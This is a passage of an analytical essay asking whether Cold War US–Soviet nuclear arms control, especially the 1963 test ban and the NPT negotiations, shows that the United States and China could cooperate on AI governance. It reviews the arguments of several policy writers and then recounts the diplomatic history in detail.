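# US–Soviet arms control as evidence that ideological rivals can cooperate on AI

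## What is the argument, and how deep was the US–Soviet enmity?

The Cold War was a contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that began soon after the Second World War and ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991. Each government regarded the other's political system as illegitimate and wanted or expected it to disappear, and each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. During the Cold War they also made agreements about nuclear weapons. They and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In 1972 the two rivals signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles.

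Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these agreements as a precedent. The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, and neither trusts the other. Some people conclude from this distrust that agreement on AI is hopeless, but these writers reply that the United States and the Soviet Union were worse enemies and still reached agreements on nuclear weapons.

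### The inference

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The US–Soviet enmity was ideological and total.
2. The two states still made lasting agreements about the most dangerous technology they had.
3. So even total ideological enmity does not, by itself, rule out such agreements.
4. The enmity between Washington and Beijing is no deeper than the US–Soviet one.
5. So that enmity does not, by itself, rule out agreement on AI.

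One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, and some people do make a universal claim about arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite the strategist Colin Gray for the view that meaningful arms control between adversaries with opposed strategic cultures is politically impossible. (The citation is in a part of the article that they say an AI model largely wrote.) They can answer the counterexample only by disputing step 2, and they do so by arguing that the Soviets complied so poorly that the treaties bound only one side. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what counts as "meaningful" arms control.

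A precedent is much less useful for judging whether agreement on AI is *likely*. That would require an estimate of how often rivals reach agreement given their enmity and other conditions, and the Cold War supplies only one pair of rivals. The three treaties are not independent trials, since the same two governments negotiated all of them and each negotiation built on the last. The estimate would also have to include failures, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international authority to take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The argument also concerns enmity by itself, so the 1963 precedent would not help if agreement on AI failed because nobody could check compliance.

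### What each side wrote about the other

Step 1 of the argument is persuasive only if the US–Soviet enmity was as deep as people remember. The two sides' internal documents suggest that it was.

In April 1950 President Harry Truman received NSC-68, a secret paper by State and Defense Department officials that shaped American policy for years. NSC-68 said that "a new fanatic faith, antithetical to our own" drove the Soviet Union to seek absolute authority over the rest of the world. It described a conflict between a free society and a slave state whose values could not be reconciled. It called for a rapid build-up of American strength, in the hope that this would eventually bring about a fundamental change in the Soviet system. It also judged that an effective plan for international control of atomic energy was out of reach until Soviet policy had changed drastically. That judgment was about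 a plan on the scale of the Baruch Plan, so the later, smaller treaties do not prove it wrong. Still, those treaties came without the change in the Soviet system that NSC-68 sought.

The Soviet texts are easier to misread, because their central phrase sounds conciliatory. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union until 1964, announced that war between the capitalist and socialist camps was no longer inevitable, and he made "peaceful coexistence" the general line of Soviet foreign policy. The phrase applied to relations between states. It ruled out a world war, which nuclear weapons would have made ruinous for both camps, but the class struggle would continue. The Communist Party's programme of 1961 defined peaceful coexistence as a specific form of class struggle, and in a speech that January Khrushchev promised support for wars of national liberation. Communists still expected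 to defeat capitalism through economic competition, propaganda and aid to revolutions.

The two states acted on their enmity. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* lists proxy wars in Vietnam, the Middle East, South Asia and Africa that continued through détente, the relaxation of tensions in the 1970s. President Richard Nixon was a convinced anti-communist. Leonid Brezhnev, who signed the ABM Treaty with him, had recently crushed a reform movement in Czechoslovakia.

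The Basic Principles that the two governments accepted alongside the ABM Treaty in 1972 complicate the picture of enmity. According to ChinaFile, the governments acknowledged each other's legitimacy as states and promised relations based on peaceful coexistence. From an American perspective, this looks like a truce over ideology, and both sides did tone down their rhetoric for a while. But "peaceful coexistence" was the Soviet phrase, and in Soviet doctrine it still meant class struggle by other means. The test ban and the NPT came before any such declaration. The strength of the whole inference also depends partly on how much ideology still influenced policy by then.

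### Arms control and the weapons it concerned

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the standard statement of the idea that enemies might cooperate over weapons while remaining enemies. They defined arms control to include "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" meant to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it occurs, or reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it.

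This definition is broader than disarmament. A treaty that leaves every existing weapon in place can count, and so can an unwritten understanding. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, give the example of the two superpowers' informal agreement not to interfere with each other's surveillance of their territory. The definition also assumes enmity, since states that do not fear each other have little need for arms control. Proponents are claiming that two governments can share an interest in avoiding a particular disaster while wanting opposite things on almost everything else, though the definition alone cannot show that arms control between them is possible.

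The first atomic bombs, which split heavy atoms, had yields measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Hydrogen bombs, which fuse light atoms, reached megatons (millions of tons). An intercontinental missile could cross the planet in about 30 minutes. A *first strike* tries to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, and a *second strike* is retaliation with whatever survives. Each superpower spread its warheads (the explosive devices) across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles so that no single attack could disarm it. Once both could retaliate after any attack, neither could protect itself by striking first. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction. Kissinger and Allison cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that even after a *successful* US first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. The remaining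 danger was a crisis in which one side believed the other was about to strike and felt it had to strike first.

### Three kinds of cooperation

"Cooperation on nuclear weapons" covers at least three activities, and they ask very different things of the participants.

In *mutual restraint*, each side gives up something it could otherwise do, as in the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Each side has to worry that the other will cheat, so being able to check compliance matters a great deal.

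*Joint denial* is an agreement between rivals to keep a technology from others. The NPT is the main example. Its burden fell largely on third countries. The superpowers gave up little, and both gained because a new nuclear state might threaten either of them.

The remaining kind is the *sharing of safety techniques*. Fear of accidental or unauthorised launches led American engineers to develop permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. A state has reasons to want its enemy's weapons to have good locks too. According to Kissinger and Allison, each superpower feared that rogue actors inside the other might get hold of a weapon, so the two discussed practices and technologies to prevent it. Such sharing does not require either side to limit its arsenal, but it can reveal information about weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined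 this risk in a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Transferring more complex techniques requires closer technical cooperation, so each side risks revealing more about its own weapons.

Proposals for AI fall into the same groups, and evidence for one group is weak evidence for another. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites US–Soviet work on preventing unintended detonations to show that rivals can cooperate even on matters tied to strategic competition. That supports the paper's modest proposal, a dialogue on topics where American and Chinese policy documents already overlap, but it would be a poor basis for expecting either country to stop training larger models.

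### Who uses the precedent

In the last year of his life, Kissinger, who had negotiated with Moscow as Nixon's national security adviser, made the best-known version of the case with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. They claim that even adversaries racing to build a weapon that could kill hundreds of millions discovered "islands of shared interests", and their examples come from all three kinds of cooperation. They dismiss pausing AI development or putting AI under the control of a global body as repeats of failed nuclear-era proposals, arguing that no great power has ever forgone a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Their own recommendations are limited to a private conversation between the two presidents, an advisory group of scientists from both countries and, later, an international agency. They concede that private companies lead AI development,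 that software is harder to count than warheads, and that AI moves too fast for negotiations that last decades.

Zhou Bo, a retired colonel of the People's Liberation Army, makes a Chinese version of the argument in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*. He credits "professionalism" between the American and Soviet militaries with averting nuclear disaster, and wants Beijing and Washington to seek a similar equilibrium in cyberspace, outer space and AI. He classes the ABM Treaty and the treaties on missile numbers as confidence-building measures, a term that usually means voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The difference matters because regular contact between officers is much easier to arrange than a ceiling on weapons. Zhou denies that China and the United States are enemies, which would make step 4 of the argument easy, yet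 he thinks reducing the risks between them could be harder.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) asks for more than either. He calls for a US–China détente based on AI arms control, and for a non-proliferation regime covering models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. That model, from the American company Anthropic, proved able to find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The regime would be joint denial in the strict sense, because two leading powers would keep a capability from everyone else.

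These essays belong to a larger literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to derive lessons for AI. They concern the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, finds three uses of the analogy that do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely:

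- It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, with which to describe a rivalry.
- It supplies warnings. The Baruch Plan failed in part because Moscow saw in it an attempt to make American dominance permanent.
- It widens the range of policies that people are prepared to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered handing the bomb to an international body.

The argument from US–Soviet treaties comes closest to the last of these, but it appeals to agreements that governments concluded, whereas Hatz's examples are mostly plans that came to nothing. Hatz also passes on two cautions from the reviewed authors: we can't observe what would have happened otherwise, and the nuclear case is a sample of one. The review included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and also make recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison worthless had little chance of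 inclusion. It is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence on whether they should.

### The view that democracies must lead first

The main opposition to these proposals comes from people who think a lead in AI matters more than an agreement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, states that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It argues that the political system that produces the best models will shape the rules for their use, and that AI could let a dictatorship rule without depending on human enforcers. It also argues that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety measures. Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with the Chinese laboratories that those controls would hold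 back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

Yet the same paper supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and says such talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines the two aims in a similar way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would coordinate rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks and admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join." His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also set limits on the democracies. They should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries," according to the summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic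 CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

So Amodei does not rule out agreement between rivals. Anthropic has even cited a Cold War treaty, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, as proof that states can verify limits on complex technology. But it also warned that such regimes took decades and that "We don't have that long," as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, reject agreement outright and want denial alone. Both versions of denial use chip controls to withhold technology from the rival itself, whereas under the NPT the two rivals jointly withheld a technology from third countries.

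Amodei and Kissinger's followers disagree mostly about whether the US should secure a large lead before negotiating, which turns on how such a lead affects the side that is behind. Anthropic expects it to make China more willing to negotiate on safety. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which steps that one state regards as defensive look like aggression to another and provoke it to arm. Ferguson's history also counts against seeking a lead first, since he holds that the Soviets would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up. He nonetheless thinks that China should negotiate now, because a state that is behind is exposed to a pre-emptive attack. The test ban fits none of these accounts neatly, because Moscow signed it in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead in nuclear weapons.

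## Why could the rivals ban most nuclear tests in 1963?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent almost five years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how often foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the draft, leaving a ban on tests everywhere else that each side could check from outside the other's territory. They finished the text in ten days.

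### Fallout and the Geneva experts

In the 1950s all three countries routinely tested nuclear weapons in the open air, setting off 231 explosions between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a Washington research institute. The most notorious was Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific on 28 February 1954. It yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected 8. Fallout, the radioactive debris that settles after an explosion, made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies were raising doubts about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001 two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests might have caused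 more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Protests against nuclear testing spread around the world. President Dwight Eisenhower was inclined to stop testing, partly to protect his country's reputation: "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954. But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue, and neither country moved to stop until March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests, which put pressure on Washington to follow. That same month a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon.

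Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to ask scientists whether anyone could monitor a ban. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and compared four methods: sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, recording tremors in the ground and picking up electromagnetic signals. They reported that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

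The report still encouraged Eisenhower enough that on 22 August, the day after the experts finished, he offered to stop testing for a year if the other two governments did the same. All three hurried through some last tests that autumn and then stopped, though no treaty required it. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

### Explosions that looked like earthquakes

An explosion in the air leaves debris that drifts across borders. A well-sealed underground explosion leaves little evidence except a tremor, and small earthquakes cause similar tremors. The instruments of 1958 could often record a tremor without showing whether it came from an explosion or an earthquake, and in those cases someone had to inspect the site to find out.

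Late in 1958 the United States ran a series of underground tests called Hardtack II. Air Force analysts concluded from the data that tremors were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had supposed, and that earthquakes the size of a small explosion were more common. When American negotiators presented the findings in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called them a diversion and refused to reopen the experts' report. The Soviets were right to doubt the numbers, according to the National Security Archive. The Air Force had badly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

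Meanwhile Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how a government might hide a test. A bomb exploded inside a huge cavity would shake the surrounding rock far less, so in theory a 100-kiloton test could look like a half-kiloton one. Even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and many officials doubted that anyone would dig one, but the theory survived scrutiny. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, using the faulty earthquake figures, told him that the Soviet Union had some 1,715 tremors a year the size of a half-kiloton explosion. Unless the United States inspected all of them, he said, it had a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

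His government responded in February 1960 by proposing to ban only the tests it could monitor. The treaty would cover all tests above ground and underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted on condition that a moratorium covered smaller explosions while scientists from all three countries studied how to detect them. By that spring two questions remained: how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections to allow. The leaders planned to settle both at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

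### The end of the moratorium

The Geneva talks and the halt in testing continued, although some American officials suspected the Soviets of testing in secret. They never established whether this was true. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it set off its first explosion on 1 September, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. President John F. Kennedy and Macmillan responded by proposing an atmospheric test ban without inspectors, which Khrushchev rejected. After the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered American tests to restart underground. He later said the United States had no choice because the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

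Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet delegate at Geneva, argued that the Soviets had resumed testing because America was ahead in weapons development and Moscow could not let it keep the advantage, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which condenses the official record in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. At the end of October the Soviets set off a 50-megaton bomb. The United States returned to atmospheric testing in April 1962, and the two countries exploded more than 200 devices in 1961 and 1962.

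The negotiators had spent three years on how to detect secret tests, but the moratorium ended with a public announcement, which inspectors would not have prevented. A treaty might have made it politically harder to resume testing, but the moratorium consisted only of separate promises by each side, and Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume from the start of 1960.

### Why three inspections and seven never met

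The quota of inspections began as a compromise. Moscow had at first demanded a veto over every visit. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested agreeing on a fixed number of visits a year, so that nobody would need to vote on each one. He named no figure but said that it need not be large. The positions then moved as follows:

| Date | Yearly inspections the US and Britain sought | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
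|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | No figure named | None |

American officials originally arrived at a figure of 20 inspections a year because they expected about 100 unidentified tremors above the 4.75 magnitude threshold and wanted to inspect a fifth of them. If a government hid five tests among those 100 events and inspectors chose their sites at random, 20 visits would give them about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about one in seven. Intelligence could have improved those odds by pointing inspectors to the right places, but Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection team had a very small chance of finding proof even at the right site.

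Khrushchev thought that even the risk of an inspection would deter cheating, so a few would be enough. He told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three visits only to reach agreement. In 1962, researchers in Project Vela, a Pentagon programme, had found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Air Force had claimed. This led the United States to ask for fewer inspections, but Soviet diplomats took the same finding as proof that none were needed.

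A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made matters worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote that he was accepting an offer of two to four inspections, which he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had made to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy had hoped that Moscow would match this reduction in American demands with a concession of its own, but Khrushchev thought he had already met the American terms and refused to allow any more inspections.

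The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the quota of inspections and leave the details for later, while the Western governments wanted to know how an inspection would work before they again lowered the number they demanded. In a joint letter of April 1963, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan admitted that this had produced an impasse. They feared that neither side would concede a point of substance without a definite treaty in return.

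Khrushchev resisted inspections because he feared spies. Kennedy offered any reasonable precaution while inspectors travelled to a site, and admitted that he didn't fully understand the difficulty. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He also had some grounds for suspecting espionage. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, and in late 1962 the Soviet security service had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer passing military secrets to the West.

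In early 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections, two more than the Soviet Union had offered. The National Security Archive doubts that closing this gap would have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban, because the two sides still disagreed about the arrangements for inspection. A treaty with so few inspections would also have needed support from senators who already thought the American position too soft.

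### Moscow, July 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for reducing Cold War tensions, announced new talks in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. The promise barely constrained him. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, his officials expected the Soviets to start a new series soon, and the United States could not be ready to test before the summer of 1964. The memorandum also shows how little Washington expected from a partial ban. At a planning meeting that June, officials spent most of their time on a separate agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, and some thought a partial ban would do nothing to stop the spread. Then on 2 July, Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans.

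Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat who had dealt with Stalin during the war, to Moscow. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev opened by withdrawing even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. Khrushchev compared American assurances about espionage to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Khrushchev said he was ready to sign a ban in three environments, which "involved no inspection".

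The remaining bargaining was fairly minor. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in exchange the Soviets accepted a right of withdrawal. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also agreed to prohibit any underground explosion that spread debris beyond the testing state's borders, as the State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* records. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances, but he did not make the treaty depend on it. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed on 5 August.

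Each side could monitor a ban that exempted underground tests without the other's help. American acoustic sensors had detected the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the parties relied only on national technical means, the monitoring equipment that a state operates without entering the other's territory. The exemption also removed most of the reason to worry about underground tests, because they could not violate the treaty.

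This explains how a treaty became possible, but not why it came in 1963. Khrushchev had already turned down an atmospheric ban from Eisenhower in April 1959 and versions of it from Kennedy and Macmillan in 1961 and August 1962. His own proposal of November 1961 covered the same three environments as the 1963 treaty, but added an open-ended moratorium on underground tests with no inspection, which the West refused. The remaining question is why he dropped that condition in the summer of 1963.

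### Did the Cuban crisis produce the treaty?

The U-2 affair had helped to wreck an agreement that was close, so a crisis alone does not explain why the rivals agreed in 1963. The usual explanation is that the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments into agreement. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The treaty followed nine months later.

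The affair publicly humiliated Khrushchev. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, summarises the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Khrushchev wanted better relations in 1960 and would have kept pursuing them even after the flight if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted America's ability to spy on him. This is only one scholar's interpretation, but it fits the subject of the talks. Negotiators in Paris still had to settle how many foreigners could come to inspect Soviet territory, and a spy flight was about the worst preparation for that discussion.

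The damage was limited. In July 1960, two months after the summit failed, Moscow said for the first time how many inspections it would accept without a veto, offering the three shown in the table. The West was asking for 20, so the leaders might well have failed to agree in Paris even if the plane had never flown.

The letters that ended the Cuban crisis have a different tone. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion". Kennedy replied the same day that "as we step back from danger" they might make real progress on disarmament, with priority given to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and banning tests. At New Year, Khrushchev and Brezhnev (1962), in *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, credited both sides with being sensible and compromising. In private,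 however, Kennedy told the West German chancellor that America had got its way because its forces were superior. Khrushchev could still present the outcome at home as a bargain, which he had not been able to do after the U-2 incident.

The U-2 flight was an affront to one side, whereas in October 1962 both leaders feared losing control of events and ending up in a nuclear war. The historian Cameron (2020) adds in *What History Can Teach* that the failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation no longer worked as a policy.

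During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, so on 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. The agreement limited no weapons and needed no inspectors, which is probably why they could settle it before the test ban.

The Cuban missile crisis had a slower and less certain effect on the treaty itself. Khrushchev's offer that December of two or three inspections came out of the post-crisis mood, but it did not produce an agreement, and by April 1963 the talks looked bleak again. The Berlin crisis of 1961 also counts against the general claim that crises encourage agreement, because it made the White House more interested in testing and was the background to the Soviet resumption of tests. Of three crises, two set the talks back and one came before a success, which relied on a draft the West had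 already written. Cuba probably made Khrushchev more willing to look for an agreement, but it did not make inspectors acceptable to him, and without an alternative that avoided them, his new willingness might not have produced a treaty.

### China and Germany

By the summer of 1963, Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to sign. The two countries were competing to lead the international communist movement, and their delegations were exchanging accusations in Moscow while Harriman was there. China was close to building a bomb and would not accept a test ban. In an 18 July cable that appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Harriman wrote that Khrushchev meant to gather as many signatures as possible and isolate China on an issue that stirred strong feelings in poorer countries. Harriman called this only a theory he was beginning to piece together, but Chinese leaders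 read the treaty in much the same way.

Kennedy, too, had China in mind. In March 1963 he had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and his advisers hoped that a ban would pressure Beijing to stop its nuclear programme. Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join the United States in acting against that programme. Khrushchev deflected Harriman's question about China, suggesting that he go to Peking if he could get a visa, and argued that the Chinese would become more restrained once they had the bomb. The two governments could therefore both use the treaty against China without agreeing on how to deal with it.

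Soviet leaders cared as much about Germany. They feared that a West Germany with its own nuclear weapons might try to overturn the division of the country. A ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for any non-nuclear state that signed to develop a first bomb. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes an unwritten bargain around the treaty in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was furious that Washington had not consulted him, but his country depended on American protection and accepted the treaty.

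Public concern about fallout gave both governments a reason for the ban they could state openly. Khrushchev told Harriman that the ban would assure people that nobody would contaminate the atmosphere further, but that it would not stop the arms race.

### What the Senate required

Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and could not expect to get them against the testimony of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In April 1963 the Chiefs were still insisting that American superiority required energetic testing "in all environments". By August they supported the treaty, on four conditions:

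- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
- well-maintained weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing if security required it;
- better monitoring of nuclear activity abroad.

Kennedy accepted the conditions. The facilities kept ready for atmospheric tests remained in being until 1993 and cost at least $1.6 billion.

The administration presented the treaty differently to different audiences. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could increase America's lead, because Americans were better at underground testing. According to the State Department's August memorandum, American officials had evidently told the Soviet ambassador earlier that summer that an atmospheric ban would help Moscow catch up in tactical weapons. Both governments may have believed they would gain. Even if they didn't, neither had to accept a clear military loss, which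 made the agreement easier to reach than a limit on weapons would have been.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

### After the treaty

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, which ended the largest source of new fallout. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and by 1980 the two countries had carried out 73 atmospheric tests, about a third as many as the signatories had in the six years to 1958. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a significant success for public health.

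The treaty achieved far less as a restraint on weapons. Washington began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate had voted. The two superpowers exploded more than a thousand more devices underground before they stopped in the early 1990s, and used these tests to develop new generations of warheads. The treaty is therefore a real but modest precedent for cooperation between enemies. The rivals gave up a dangerous and unpopular way of testing while they had another, and each could see for itself whether the other was complying. A comprehensive ban would have required much more of them, and they failed to agree on one even in the months after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments signed one in 1996, but the United States has never ratified it.

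## Why did they work together to keep the bomb from other states?

A country with its own nuclear weapons needs a powerful ally less and has less reason to do what that ally wants. Both superpowers had learned this by the mid-1960s. France tested a bomb in 1960, and in 1966 it completed its withdrawal from the military command of the American-led NATO alliance and told foreign troops to leave. The Soviet Union had promised to help China acquire nuclear weapons but stopped helping when the two governments fell out, and China built a bomb without further help.

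New nuclear states might also draw the superpowers into wars. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, quotes a 1964 warning from William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that if smaller countries had nuclear weapons, the great powers would be more likely to join conflicts that might otherwise have stayed local. According to Cameron, Washington feared that intervening in a regional nuclear confrontation involving a Soviet ally could lead to war with Moscow, but that if it stayed out, its other allies might stop believing its promises.

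China's first test, in October 1964, made the problem urgent. The CIA considered China "near the margin of bare subsistence", so the test suggested that many other governments could build a bomb if they wanted one badly enough. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, warned President Lyndon Johnson that if countries such as India and Egypt built one too, American influence would shrink in Asia and the Middle East, and nobody could then expect West Germany to forgo the bomb. Cameron finds similar worries in Moscow, but his evidence is much thinner, largely hints that the Kremlin gave in public and in private.

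### The Irish resolution and the multilateral force

Ireland had raised the issue at the United Nations in the late 1950s, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution calling for a treaty under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. The resolution did not define handing over control, and the superpowers spent most of the next five years arguing about what it meant.

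The dispute was about West Germany. Since 1954 the United States had kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe. Americans held the warheads, and allied crews trained to deliver them in a war. In December 1960 the US government proposed giving NATO a multilateral nuclear force. The original plan was for five American submarines carrying nuclear missiles, but by 1963 it was for a fleet of surface ships with crews from several countries. The American president would keep a veto over any launch. American officials meant the force to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, because West Germany would have less reason to build its own bomb if it had a share in a joint fleet.

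Soviet officials thought it would have the opposite effect. In April 1963, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would begin by replacing the force's unanimity rule with majority voting, which would end the American veto (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). The Soviets also objected that German sailors on the ships would have access to the missiles.

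Khrushchev was more flexible with his allies than his diplomats were with the Americans. In October 1963 he told the other governments of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear arrangements as long as a treaty kept the weapons out of West German hands. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces explicitly. Gomułka was also content for China to have the bomb, since it would weaken the United States, but Khrushchev was not. The two superpowers therefore had a stronger interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than their allies did. When Khrushchev fell from power a year later, the Warsaw Pact governments pressed his successors to take a harder line.

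Germany also mattered to Moscow in other negotiations. Lawrence Weiler, an American official who worked on the treaty, recalls in the Arms Control Association's *Lawrence Weiler* that the Soviets would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until the two governments had settled Germany's nuclear future. On the day they signed the NPT, the United States announced that the two would hold such talks, and Weiler says the timing was no coincidence.

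### How the plan died

The multilateral force had few supporters even in the West. The Pentagon considered it redundant. France lobbied against it, Britain put forward a rival scheme, and West Germany was the only ally that strongly wanted it. Late in 1964 Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies. According to Alberque, he then leaked his own classified order to a newspaper so that both Moscow and the force's supporters in the State Department would understand his position. Some of those supporters kept promoting the force anyway.

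In 1965 McNamara, still defense secretary, proposed that instead of a shared fleet, NATO create a committee in which West Germany and other allies would help plan how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. Officials called the committee the "software" solution and the fleet the "hardware" one. The Soviets objected to the committee too, at least in public, and American officials could not tell whether the Soviets were really worried or only wanted to divide NATO.

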